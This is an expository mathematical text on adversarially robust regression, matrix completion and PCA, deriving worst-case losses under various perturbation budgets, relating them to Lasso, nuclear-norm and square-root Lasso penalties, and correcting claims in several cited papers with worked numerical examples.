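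Let $\kappa(p,r)$ be the largest possible ratio $\|u\|_p/\|u\|_r$ for vectors with $n$ entries, which is $n^{1/p-1/r}$ if $p\le r$ and 1 otherwise. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that

$$\|z\|_p+\frac{R}{\kappa(r,p)}\ \le\ \max_{\|u\|_r\le R}\|z-u\|_p\ \le\ \|z\|_p+\kappa(p,r)\,R .$$

The upper bound again follows from the triangle inequality, where $\kappa(p,r)R$ is the size of the largest shift, measured in the norm of the loss. For the lower bound, the adversary uses a shift opposite to $z$, scaled to fit the budget. This shift is always available but may not be the best choice. The two penalties differ in strength by a factor of $n^{|1/p-1/r|}$.

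The upper bound is exact for every residual in the matched case $p=r$, and also for $p=1$ and $p=\infty$ whatever the budget. Under the $\ell_1$ loss, the magnitudes of the residual and the shift add in each entry where their signs agree, and the adversary can choose the signs of a largest shift freely. Under the $\ell_\infty$ loss, only the largest entry of the residual counts, so the adversary concentrates the shift there. For other values of $p$, the triangle inequality is an equality only if the shift is parallel to the residual. The largest shifts point in only a few directions, so the upper bound is strict for almost every residual.

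| Budget of radius $\lambda$ on | Penalty in the upper bound, $\ell_p$ loss | Exact for |
|---|---|---|
| Induced norm $h\to\ell_p$ | $\lambda h(\beta)$ | every $p$ |
| Any Schatten norm | $\kappa(p,2)\,\lambda\|\beta\|_2$ | $p=1,\,2,\,\infty$ |
| Entrywise $\ell_q$ norm | $\kappa(p,q)\,\lambda\|\beta\|_{q^*}$ | $p=1,\,q,\,\infty$ |
| Induced norm $a\to r$ | $\kappa(p,r)\,\lambda\|\beta\|_a$ | $p=1,\,r,\,\infty$ |

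The last row with $r=\infty$ covers per-example budgets.

The most natural mismatch between loss and budget pairs the Euclidean loss with a limit on the error in every entry of the data, such as a rounding error. With a limit of 0.1 and weights $(3,4)$, the adversary can shift each residual independently by up to $0.1\times(3+4)=0.7$, and it maximizes the loss by pushing each one away from zero. Three residual vectors of length 5 can therefore have three different worst-case losses.

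| Residuals | After the perturbation | Lower bound | Worst length | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,0)$ | $(5.7,\,0.7)$ | 5.70 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| $(3,4)$ | $(3.7,\,4.7)$ | 5.70 | 5.98 | 5.99 |
| $(3.54,\,3.54)$ | $(4.24,\,4.24)$ | 5.70 | 5.99 | 5.99 |

No function of $\beta$ alone can account for these numbers, because the weights are the same in every row. The squared worst case is

$$\|z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|\beta\|_1\|z\|_1+n\lambda^2\|\beta\|_1^2 ,$$

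and the middle term depends on the sum of the absolute residuals. At a given length this sum is largest when the residuals are all the same size. An entrywise $\ell_1$ budget has the opposite effect, since the adversary then spends everything on the largest residual and does most damage when the errors are already concentrated there.

With two examples the bounds are close together, but with 100 they allow any penalty strength from 0.1 to 1. If the residual length is 50 and the weights are still $(3,4)$, the worst-case length is 57 when the residuals are equal in size and 51.2 when one example has all the error. Ordinary data are usually nearer to the first case. For Gaussian residuals, $\|z\|_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt n\,\|z\|_2$, which gives a worst-case length of about 55.8. A Lasso with strength $0.8\sqrt n\,\lambda$ would be a reasonable surrogate for such data, while the strength $\lambda$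 that one might infer from the matched theory would understate the damage by a factor of about eight.

The worst case has a closed form and is convex in $\beta$, so the learner can minimise it directly even without an equivalent penalty.

### Robust solutions that no penalty reproduces

The mismatch between the bounds matters because tuning the penalty strength can fail to recover the robust solution. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that a robust solution may not solve the penalised problem at any strength. Their claim is correct, but the example in their preprint does not prove it.

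Their example has one feature with values $(2,1,0)$, three answers equal to 1, the Euclidean loss, and an adversary who may shift the residuals by a total of $\lambda|\beta|$. According to the preprint, the robust solution is $3/5$ at every radius, while the penalised solutions lie strictly between 0 and $3/5$. But for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 the third residual is the largest, so the adversary puts the whole shift there, and the squared worst case is

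$$(1-2\beta)^2+(1-\beta)^2+(1+\lambda\beta)^2 .$$

Its minimiser is $(3-\lambda)/(5+\lambda^2)$ for $\lambda<3$ and 0 for $\lambda\ge 3$. At $\lambda=1$ the solution is $1/3$, with a squared worst case of 2.33, compared with 2.76 at $3/5$. The penalised solution also falls continuously from $3/5$ to 0 as its strength grows, so the two methods give the same set of solutions, but at different strengths.

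Even with two features, the robust solution can differ from every solution of the matching penalised problem, which minimises $\|z\|_2+\rho\|\beta\|_1$. Suppose three examples have features $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,0)$ and answers 6, 5 and 13, with the Euclidean loss and a limit of 0.2 on every entry of $\Delta$. The robust solution is $\beta=(3,2)$. Its residuals are $(3,1,13)$, and the adversary pushes them to $(4,2,14)$. The derivative of the worst-case loss is zero there, which is sufficient for optimality because the problem is convex. But the weights $(3.1,1.9)$ have the same $\ell_1$ norm and a slightly smaller squared residual, 178.85 instead of 179, so they have a lower penalised loss than $(3,2)$ at every $\rho$. The robust problem favours $(3,2)$ because the middle term of the formula above depends on the sum of the absolute residuals, which is 17 for $(3,2)$ and 17.1 for $(3.1,1.9)$.

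The preprint also states that the set of solutions over all radii and the set over all penalty strengths may have no point in common. That cannot happen when the loss is a norm and the budget is a norm ball. By the lower bound, the adversary's damage grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\|\beta\|$, while the weights can reduce the residual by at most a constant multiple of $\|\beta\|$. Beyond some radius, the damage outweighs any such reduction, so $\beta=0$ solves both problems. In the two-feature example, the solutions differ as long as both weights are positive and coincide again once the first weight reaches zero.

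## Matrix completion and principal component analysis with corrupted entries

In matrix completion and principal component analysis (PCA), the learner chooses a matrix $\Theta$, rather than a vector of weights as in regression, to approximate a data table $Y$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns.

Matrix completion fills in the missing entries of a partly observed table. The best-known case is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films from the few ratings each had given. Missing entries can't be predicted if they are unrelated to the observed ones, so the usual methods assume the table has low rank, meaning a few factors explain nearly all of it. In a table of rank one, every rating is a number for the user times a number for the film. With 1,500 users and 500 films, 2,000 numbers then determine all 750,000 entries.

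PCA finds the matrix of rank at most $k$ that is closest to a full table of data. It computes the singular value decomposition and keeps the $k$ largest singular values. For the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$, used earlier to compare norms, the best rank-one approximation is $\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}$. Its Frobenius distance from the original is 2.24, which equals the dropped singular value.

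No such formula exists for a table with gaps, and the limit on the rank makes the problem non-convex. The common surrogate replaces the rank with the nuclear norm:

$$\min_\Theta\ \|Y-\Theta\|_E+\lambda\|\Theta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_E$ is the root of the sum of squares over the set $E$ of observed entries. The surrogate can change the answer. If a table has first row $(1,2)$ and second row $(2,?)$, only a 4 in the gap gives rank one. But the nuclear norm is then 5, and a 1 in the gap lowers it to 4, its minimum.

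### A nuclear-norm penalty from an adversary

In regression, the data matrix turns the weights into predictions, and the adversary corrupts that conversion. In matrix completion there is hardly anything to convert, because the prediction for entry $(i,j)$ is simply $\Theta_{ij}$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver let the adversary corrupt it anyway, by adding to each prediction a weighted sum of all the entries of $\Theta$, with weights of the adversary's choice. One could think of crosstalk between sensors, or of users who influence each other's ratings. If $\Delta(\Theta)$ is the table of these sums, the min-max problem is

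$$\min_\Theta\ \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\ g\big(Y-\Theta-\Delta(\Theta)\big).$$

Written as one long vector, $\Theta$ plays the part of the regression weights and the data matrix is the identity, so the rank-one argument carries over. Suppose the budget requires $g(\Delta(M))\le\lambda h(M)$ for every matrix $M$, where $h$ is a norm. With $Z=Y-\Theta$, the worst case is then exactly $g(Z)+\lambda h(\Theta)$. If $h$ is the nuclear norm and $g(Z)\ne0$, the adversary reaches it with

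$$\hat\Delta(M)=-\lambda\,\langle V,M\rangle\,\frac{Z}{g(Z)},$$

where $V$ has spectral norm one and $\langle V,\Theta\rangle=\|\Theta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}$. This map condenses the whole table into one number and spreads that number over the entries in proportion to the residuals, so all residuals grow by the same factor.

With $g=\|\cdot\|_E$, the worst case is the objective of nuclear-norm matrix completion. This budget does not limit how the adversary changes the missing entries. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that limiting those changes too leaves the penalty the same, because the worst-case map can leave the missing entries unchanged. When no entries are missing, the same argument gives versions of PCA with a nuclear-norm penalty and either the Frobenius or the spectral norm as the loss.

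They also derive the budget from the rank itself, much as they derived the Lasso's budget from the number of nonzero weights. The requirement is now $g(\Delta(M))\le\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(M)$ for all $M$ with singular values of at most 1, and the argument uses rank-one matrices instead of single features.

As in regression, any other norm $h$ would have produced its own penalty. The nuclear norm is preferable here because several other natural budgets are useless for matrix completion. If the budget limits a Schatten norm of $\Delta$, treated as an $mn \times mn$ matrix, the penalty is $\lambda\|\Theta\|_F$. A missing entry then appears only in the penalty, so the learner sets it to zero whatever the observed entries are. The nuclear norm avoids this because it depends on how rows and columns are related.

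### How the radius limits the rank

For a full table and the Frobenius loss, the radius has a direct effect on the rank. Suppose the robust solution has rank $k$ and does not reproduce $Y$ exactly. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Z/\|Z\|_F=\lambda V$, where $V$ has at least $k$ singular values equal to 1. The left-hand side has length 1 and the right-hand side has length at least $\lambda\sqrt k$, so

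$$k\le 1/\lambda^2 .$$

By contrast, a radius $\lambda\le1/\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(Y)}$ is too small to make the learner simplify anything, and $\Theta=Y$ is optimal. For a table of rank 500, this threshold is about 0.045.

For the $2\times2$ matrix above, the solution is the matrix itself up to $\lambda=0.71$ and zero from $\lambda=0.95$. Between these values it has rank one. At $\lambda=0.8$ it is $\begin{pmatrix}0.83&0.83\\2.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$, with a robust loss of 6.71. Ordinary PCA keeps the same direction but doesn't shrink it, and its rank-one approximation has a robust loss of 7.60, which is worse than the 7.16 from leaving the matrix unchanged.

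### Budgets for which only bounds remain

When the budget and the loss use different norms, the regression results hold with $n$ replaced by the number of entries, $N=mn$, so the norm ratio $\kappa(p,q)$ is for vectors with $N$ entries.

| Budget of radius $\lambda$ on $\Delta$ | Penalty in the upper bound, entrywise $\ell_p$ loss | Exact for |
|---|---|---|
| Induced norm, nuclear $\to$ loss | $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_{\mathrm{nuc}}$ | every $p$ |
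| Any Schatten norm | $\kappa(p,2)\,\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_F$ | $p=1,\,2,\,\infty$ |
| Entrywise $\ell_q$ norm | $\kappa(p,q)\,\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_{q^*}$ (entrywise) | $p=1,\,q,\,\infty$ |
| Entrywise $\ell_q$ norm, separately for each column | $\kappa_m(p,q)\,\lambda\,\big(\sum_j\lVert\Theta_j\rVert_{q^*}^p\big)^{1/p}$ | $p=1$ |

With the Frobenius loss and a limit on each coefficient of $\Delta$, the penalties in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which is about 866 for a 1,500 by 500 table.

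In the last row the adversary has a separate map for each column $\Theta_j$, and $\kappa_m$ is the same ratio for the $m$ entries of a column. Bertsimas and Copenhaver suggest this model for film ratings, where errors may affect a user's own ratings but not those of other users. They state in their preprint that the penalty is exact for $p=1$, for $p=\infty$ and whenever $p=q$ in every column. With two or more columns, only the case $p=1$ is correct. In a table with one row, residuals $(1,0)$, fit $(0,1)$ and $\lambda=1$, the adversary can't change the first residual, because the map for that column multiplies a zero. The worst residuals are $(1,1)$, with a Euclidean length of 1.41 and a maximum of 1, while the formula gives 2 in both cases. The penalty is still an upper bound, but the solution under this budget also fills every missing entry with zero.

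### Errors in the recorded entries

Bertsimas and Copenhaver set aside errors in $Y$ itself, since these only replace the loss $g(Z)$ with another loss, $\max_\Delta g(Z+\Delta)$. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) works out this new loss for several models, including matrix completion. The learner keeps a nuclear-norm penalty of strength $c$, which the adversary can't influence. If the recorded entries differ from the true ones by an error within the budget, the robust loss bounds the learner's loss on the true values of the observed entries, but it gives no guarantee for the missing ones.

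With a Frobenius budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case squared loss is $(\|Z\|_E+\varepsilon)^2$, by the triangle inequality. The adversary reaches it by moving every recorded value away from the fit in proportion to its residual. For $\varepsilon=0.6$, residuals of $(1,2,2)$ become $(1.2,2.4,2.4)$, and the squared error rises from 9 to 12.96.

This adversary changes less than one might expect. The derivative of the robust loss is the ordinary derivative times $1+\varepsilon/\|Z\|_E$, so unless the fit is perfect, the robust solution also solves the ordinary problem with the penalty strength

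$$c'=\frac{c}{1+\varepsilon/\|Z\|_E}.$$

In the example, $c'=c/1.2$, so protecting against errors in the recorded entries amounts to using a *weaker* nuclear-norm penalty and fitting those entries more closely. A learner who already tunes $c$ on held-out data gains essentially nothing from this protection.

A Frobenius budget couples the entries. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on every entry separates them, just as a per-example budget separates examples, and the worst case becomes

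$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(|Z_{ij}|+\varepsilon)^2=\|Z\|_E^2+2\varepsilon\sum_{(i,j)\in E}|Z_{ij}|+|E|\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

For the same residuals and $\varepsilon=0.6$, this equals 16.08. As with entrywise errors in regression, the middle term depends on the sum of the absolute residuals, and in general no change of $c$ reproduces it. Here the middle term tends to make some residuals exactly zero.

### Yes-or-no entries and the hinge loss

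If the entries are labels of $+1$ or $-1$, such as votes, the learner can use the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-Y_{ij}\Theta_{ij})$, which is zero when the score $\Theta_{ij}$ has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. In the work of Maurya and colleagues, the adversary perturbs the labels, so a vote of 1 might become 0.8.

With a limit of $\varepsilon$ on every entry, the adversary moves each label against the sign of its score, and the loss for the entry becomes

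$$\max\big(0,\ 1-Y_{ij}\Theta_{ij}+\varepsilon|\Theta_{ij}|\big).$$

For $\varepsilon<1$, a score with the right sign now needs a magnitude of at least $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ to bring the loss to zero. For $\varepsilon\ge1$, the adversary can erase any label, and the learner can do no better than set all scores to zero.

A Frobenius budget requires the adversary to decide which entries are worth attacking, because a small change to a label has no effect where the score is far beyond the margin. For a set $S$ of entries, the best attack moves each label in proportion to its score. The worst case is

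$$\max_{S\subseteq E}\ \Big[\sum_{S}(1-Y_{ij}\Theta_{ij})+\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{S}\Theta_{ij}^2}\,\Big].$$

For $\varepsilon\le1$, the best $S$ contains the entries with the smallest products $Y_{ij}\Theta_{ij}$, so sorting the products and trying every cutoff is enough to find it. With larger budgets, the best $S$ may also include some entries with very large products.

Maurya and colleagues also sort the products, but they print the perturbations as $-\varepsilon\Theta_{ij}$ for the entrywise limit and $-\varepsilon\Theta_{ij}/\sqrt{|S|}$ for the Frobenius budget. The first uses exactly the allowed budget only when every score has size 1, and the second only when the scores on $S$ have root mean square 1. With three labels of $+1$, scores of 0.5, 1.2 and 3, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the clean loss is 0.5. Under the entrywise limit, the true worst case is 1.15, but the printed formula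 gives 3.65 because it moves the third label by 1.5 and reverses its sign. Under the Frobenius budget, the worst case is 0.95, but the formula gives 0.90 because it uses less than the full budget.

### Small errors everywhere, or gross errors in a few entries

A norm budget describes many modest errors better than a few very large ones. If someone enters a rating of 50 for a 5, or creates fake accounts, the learner should largely ignore the affected entries. The squared-loss adversaries instead increase the pull of these entries on the fit. Under the entrywise limit, the loss gradient for a residual of size $|z|$ has magnitude $2(|z|+\varepsilon)$, compared with $2|z|$ for the ordinary squared loss. An outlier therefore still pulls harder than any other entry.

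Methods for gross errors limit the influence of each residual on the fit. *Robust PCA* usually refers to minimising the sum of absolute residuals plus $\lambda\|\Theta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}$, assuming the table is a low-rank matrix plus a few arbitrary errors. *Adversarial Robust Low Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020) considers an adversary who can add arbitrary values to some of the outputs. It combines a nuclear-norm penalty with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones.

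Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that robust PCA is not a robust version of ordinary PCA in their sense. At $\Theta=0$ their adversary has no effect, so the robust loss equals the original loss. The robust loss can therefore match the robust PCA objective only if the original loss is the sum of absolute residuals. Robust PCA thus tolerates gross errors because of its choice of loss, and the linear adversary contributes only the nuclear norm.

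Recovering a matrix with both missing entries and gross errors is still an active problem. Vaknin Laufer and Nadler (2025), in *RGNMR*, report that existing methods need a relatively large number of observed entries and may fail if the assumed rank is too high. Many also fail when the matrix is even mildly ill-conditioned, meaning that its nonzero singular values differ a lot in size. Vaknin Laufer and Nadler propose a matrix factorisation method designed to overcome these limitations.

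### Experiments on film ratings and votes

Maurya and colleagues tested their worst-case perturbations on two matrix completion tasks. One used Netflix ratings, limited to the 1,500 users and 500 films with the most ratings. The other used 1,176 votes by 435 members of the US House of Representatives in the first session of the 110th Congress. They randomly split the known entries of each data set into training and test sets.

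They trained each model by projected gradient descent in three ways: without perturbation, with a random perturbation, and with the worst perturbation for the current fit, recomputed at every step. Computing the worst perturbation added little training time. On the Netflix data, training took 9.85 seconds without perturbation and 10.94 seconds with the worst perturbation under the Frobenius budget.

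| Data and budget | Measure on test entries | No perturbation | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, Frobenius | mean squared error | 4.783 | 4.894 | 3.2 |
| Netflix, entrywise maximum | mean squared error | 4.783 | 4.783 | 3.869 |
| House votes, Frobenius | accuracy | 94.9% | 79.1% | 95.2% |
| House votes, entrywise maximum | accuracy | 92.4% | 60.7% | 92.5% |

The large Netflix gains are relative to a very weak baseline. Ratings run from 1 to 5 stars, so always guessing 3 gives a mean squared error of at most 4, reached only if every rating is a 1 or a 5. If the errors are in stars, the model trained without perturbation did worse than this constant guess. The Frobenius result also can't be evidence of a benefit unique to adversarial training, since a weaker penalty can give the same solution without an adversary. A likely explanation for the gains is that the baseline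 shrank its predictions too much or had not finished training. The worst-case perturbation lengthens every gradient step on the loss, which would help in either case.

For the House votes, the gains of 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points are too small to be very meaningful. Training without perturbation should not depend on the budget, yet its accuracy differs by 2.5 points between the two rows. Maurya and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

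The sharp drop under random perturbation is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report $\varepsilon$ or the size of the random perturbations. If the runs used the printed hinge formulas, the worst-case perturbations were much smaller than the budget wherever the scores were small, so the comparison was partly between strong random noise and a weak adversary.

A random split gives training and test entries from the same distribution, however diverse the users and films are. These results therefore don't measure generalisation to new distributions, although the preprint presents them as a significant improvement in it. The abstract of the conference version, *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), describes the experiments only as sanity checks.

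None of the tests involves an attack on the finished model. In matrix completion such an attack isn't well defined, because the model is a filled-in table that takes no new input. The realistic threat is someone who alters ratings before training. To test that, one would corrupt the training entries, refit the table with and without the defence, and compare errors on clean held-out entries.

### Attacks on new examples in PCA

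An adversary can attack PCA at test time, when a fitted model compresses new examples. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) considers a model that compresses an example $x$ to the single number $\beta\cdot x$ and reconstructs it as $\alpha(\beta\cdot x)$. The adversary perturbs $x$ before the compression, by at most $\delta$ in some $\ell_p$ norm, and the loss is the squared distance from the reconstruction to the clean $x$. The perturbation affects the loss only through the change $r$ in the compressed number. By the definition of the dual norm, $r$ can take any value between $-\delta\|\beta\|_{p^*}$ and $\delta\|\beta\|_{p^*}$, so the adversary's problem has only one variable.

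In the simplest case, $\alpha=\beta$ and $\beta$ has Euclidean length 1. The clean reconstruction error is then orthogonal to $\beta$, so the worst squared error is the clean squared error plus $\delta^2\|\beta\|_{p^*}^2$. Under a Euclidean budget, the added term is $\delta^2$ for every $\beta$, so ordinary PCA is optimal. If the adversary can change each feature by up to $\delta$, the added term is $\delta^2\|\beta\|_1^2$. With $d$ features, this term ranges from $\delta^2$ when $\beta$ uses a single feature to $d\,\delta^2$ when it weights all features equally, so this budget favours components that use few features.

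## Linear regression with a budget per example or on average

The PCA adversary at the end of the last section had the same budget for every new example, and a regression adversary can have one too. It may move the features $x_i$ of each example by a perturbation $\delta_i$ with $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$, and the learner minimises the resulting mean squared residual. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares the solutions of this problem with those of ridge regression and the Lasso.

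### Every residual grows by the same amount

Let $z_i=y_i-x_i\cdot\beta$ be the clean residual. After the perturbation it is $z_i-\delta_i\cdot\beta$. As in the PCA problem, the adversary can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ either way. It shifts it away from the answer, so the robust loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}(z_i-\delta_i\cdot\beta)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|z_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

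The adversary with a whole-matrix budget moved each example in proportion to its residual. This one moves every example by the full distance $\varepsilon$, even those that the model fits perfectly. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|z_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

With a max-norm budget, this is the worst-case loss divided by $n$ when the perturbation to each entry of the data is limited. Because of the middle term, the objective is again not the squared loss plus a fixed penalty.

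A per-example budget can still act like an ordinary penalty. If the features have mean zero, the model has no intercept, and the coefficients are small enough that every prediction stays below its (positive) answer, then all residuals are positive and their mean equals the mean answer $\bar y$, whatever the coefficients. The middle term of the expanded squared loss becomes $2\varepsilon\bar y\|\beta\|_*$, a penalty with a fixed weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to prove that, within this range, a max-norm budget gives a Lasso solution. On a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, they found that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients along the whole path from weak to strong regularisation. A Euclidean budget gives coefficients much like those of ridge, except that they reach zero at a finite budget.

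### A common budget for all examples

To define an average budget for distributions, picture the data set as $n$ piles of probability mass, each of size $1/n$. A transport plan $\pi$ moves this mass to new places. The $p$-Wasserstein distance between the data distribution $\hat P$ and another distribution $Q$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$W_p(Q,\hat P)=\Big(\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\|x'-x\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

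The adversary chooses $Q$ from the Wasserstein ball $W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$. Any change to a response has infinite transport cost, so the adversary can move only the features. It may split the mass of a single example and move the parts to different feature vectors.

This maximisation over distributions has a much simpler dual. As Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, state it, for finite $p$ the robust loss equals

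$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'}\big[L(x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ penalises transport at the same rate for every example. Once $\gamma$ is fixed, the problem splits into one subproblem per example. For the squared loss, the best direction is the same as before, so we only need to choose the distance $t$ that maximises $(|z_i|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2-\gamma t^p$. For $p=\infty$ there is no penalty, and the problem is the one with a budget per example.

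If $p<2$, the gain grows like $t^2$ while the budget used grows only like $t^p$, so the robust loss is infinite unless $\beta=0$. For example, the adversary can move a fraction $m$ of the mass by a distance $D$, with $mD^p=\varepsilon^p$ to use the whole budget. The loss then rises by at least $mD^2\|\beta\|_*^2=\varepsilon^pD^{2-p}\|\beta\|_*^2$, which grows without bound as $D$ increases. This attack requires moving ever smaller fractions of an example. An adversary that can only move whole examples, with a limit on their mean displacement, causes a finite loss, so this budget is much tighter than a 1-Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

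For $p\ge2$, splitting an example never helps. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, write the squared residual as a function of the amount $\nu=t^p$ spent on the example. This function, $(|z_i|+\nu^{1/p}\|\beta\|_*)^2$, is concave in $\nu$ when $p\ge2$, so spending different amounts on different parts of one example lowers the average. The robust loss is therefore

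$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|z_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

They call this the robust quadratic form. It is the per-example problem, except that the adversary chooses each example's allowance $t_i$ subject to a common budget. Earlier work had shown that this maximum is a lower bound on the robust loss, but had proved equality in general only for $p=\infty$. Stefansson and colleagues prove equality for linear regression with every $p$ from 2 to infinity.

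### How the adversary divides the budget

With $p=\infty$, the adversary sets every $t_i$ to $\varepsilon$, which gives the per-example loss. With $p=2$, the best allowances are proportional to the absolute residuals, and the robust loss is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

If the transport cost uses the max-norm, the dual norm is $\|\beta\|_1$. Minimising this loss is then the same as minimising the square-root Lasso objective, which is the root-mean-square residual plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1$. A Euclidean cost gives the square-root version of ridge regression. Mehrabi and colleagues prove the Euclidean formula for any data distribution, not only for a finite sample.

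The square-root Lasso also arose from the whole-matrix problem in which the adversary could change each feature column by a limited length. With column limits of $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, the two objectives have the same minimiser, although one adversary perturbs the data feature by feature and the other example by example. We therefore can't tell from the Lasso penalty alone which kind of error it guards against.

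For two examples with residuals of 1 and 3, a dual norm of 5 and a budget of 0.1, the mean squared residual without an adversary is 5. Under the per-example budget, both residuals grow by 0.5, and the loss is $(1.5^2+3.5^2)/2=7.25$. Under the average budget with $p=2$, the loss is $(\sqrt5+0.5)^2\approx7.49$.

| $p$ | Allowance for residual 1 | Allowance for residual 3 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
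| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 7.49 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.117 | 7.36 |
| 6 | 0.089 | 0.107 | 7.29 |
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 7.25 |

The adversary spends more on the larger residual because the squared loss is steeper there. A larger $p$ makes unequal allowances more expensive.

For $p$ strictly between 2 and infinity, there is no closed form, but there are close bounds on both sides. An equal division is always allowed, so the per-example loss is a lower bound. For an upper bound, let $M_q(v)$ be the power mean $(\frac1n\sum_i|v_i|^q)^{1/q}$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. Hölder's inequality then shows that the robust loss is at most

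$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*M_q(z)+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

This is exact for $p=2$ and $p=\infty$. In the example with $p=3$ it gives 7.38, and the true value is 7.36. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order approximation, which gives 7.13 and so understates the loss.

### Budgets that give an exact fit or a zero solution

If the budget is large enough, the learner does best to set all coefficients to zero. At $\beta=0$ the adversary can't change the loss. Now suppose it shifts each $x_i$ against the sign of $y_i$, all along the direction of $X^\top y$. With the best division of the budget, it can reduce the norm of $X^\top y$ by up to $n\varepsilon M_q(y)$. Once $X^\top y$ is zero, the features are useless for linear prediction, so no other $\beta$ has a lower worst case. This happens when

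$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n\,M_q(y)},$$

and Stefansson and colleagues prove that zero is optimal only in that case. Since $M_q(y)$ is largest for $q=2$, the average budget with $p=2$ forces the coefficients to zero at the smallest radius.

More surprisingly, the robust solution can fit the data exactly when the budget is small. Suppose there are more features than examples and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so that many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The robust loss of each exact fit is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ for every $p\ge2$, so the best one is the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest dual norm. Allowing a small residual of size $s$ would permit a smaller norm, but the residual would increase the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon s$, while the smaller norm would reduce it only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2s$.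 The minimum-norm interpolator therefore minimizes the robust loss for all $\varepsilon$ below some positive radius.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single data point, where $x$ has Euclidean length 1 and the target is 1. For $\beta=ax$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, the robust loss is $(1-(1-\varepsilon)a)^2$. This loss decreases as $a$ grows if $\varepsilon<1$ and increases if $\varepsilon>1$, so the solution jumps from $a=1$, an exact fit, to $a=0$ as $\varepsilon$ passes 1. Ridge regression with coefficient $\mu$ gives $a=1/(1+\mu)$, which approaches 1 only as $\mu$ goes to zero.

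In general, the threshold for an exact fit depends on the vector $\alpha$ that maximises $\alpha\cdot y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$. The minimum-norm interpolator is optimal exactly when

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{n\|\alpha\|_\infty}\ \ (p>2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac1{\sqrt n\,\|\alpha\|_2}\ \ (p=2).$$

If several vectors $\alpha$ attain the maximum, we use the one with the smallest norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved the result for $p=\infty$, and Stefansson and colleagues extended it to the other cases. The learner can find the threshold by solving a convex program before fitting a model.

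For example, take two examples with features $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, answers 1 and 3, and the Euclidean norm. Then $\alpha=(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$.

| $p$ | Exact fit up to | Zero solution from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.744 |
| ∞ | 0.527 | 0.791 |

As the budget grows, the solution with $p=2$ jumps straight from an exact fit to zero, while with the per-example budget there is a range in between where it is neither. The exact fit stays optimal up to the largest budget under $p=2$, even though that adversary is the strongest. Being free to divide the budget among examples gains the adversary nothing when all residuals are zero, but it raises the worst-case loss of every alternative to the exact fit.

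*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had already stated that a positive threshold exists. It also states, incorrectly, that some exact fit is optimal whenever $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$ in absolute value. In the example above that entry is 1, but at $\varepsilon=0.6$ the interpolator $(1,3,0)$ has a per-example loss of 3.60, while the coefficients $(1,\,2.5,\,0)$ have a loss of 3.54.

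Stefansson and colleagues confirmed the exact thresholds in simulations with 30 examples, 60 Gaussian features and $p=2$, 3, 6 and infinity. The training error dropped to the level of numerical precision at the predicted radius, which was the same for the three larger values of $p$ and higher for $p=2$. The coefficients reached zero at a different predicted radius for each $p$.

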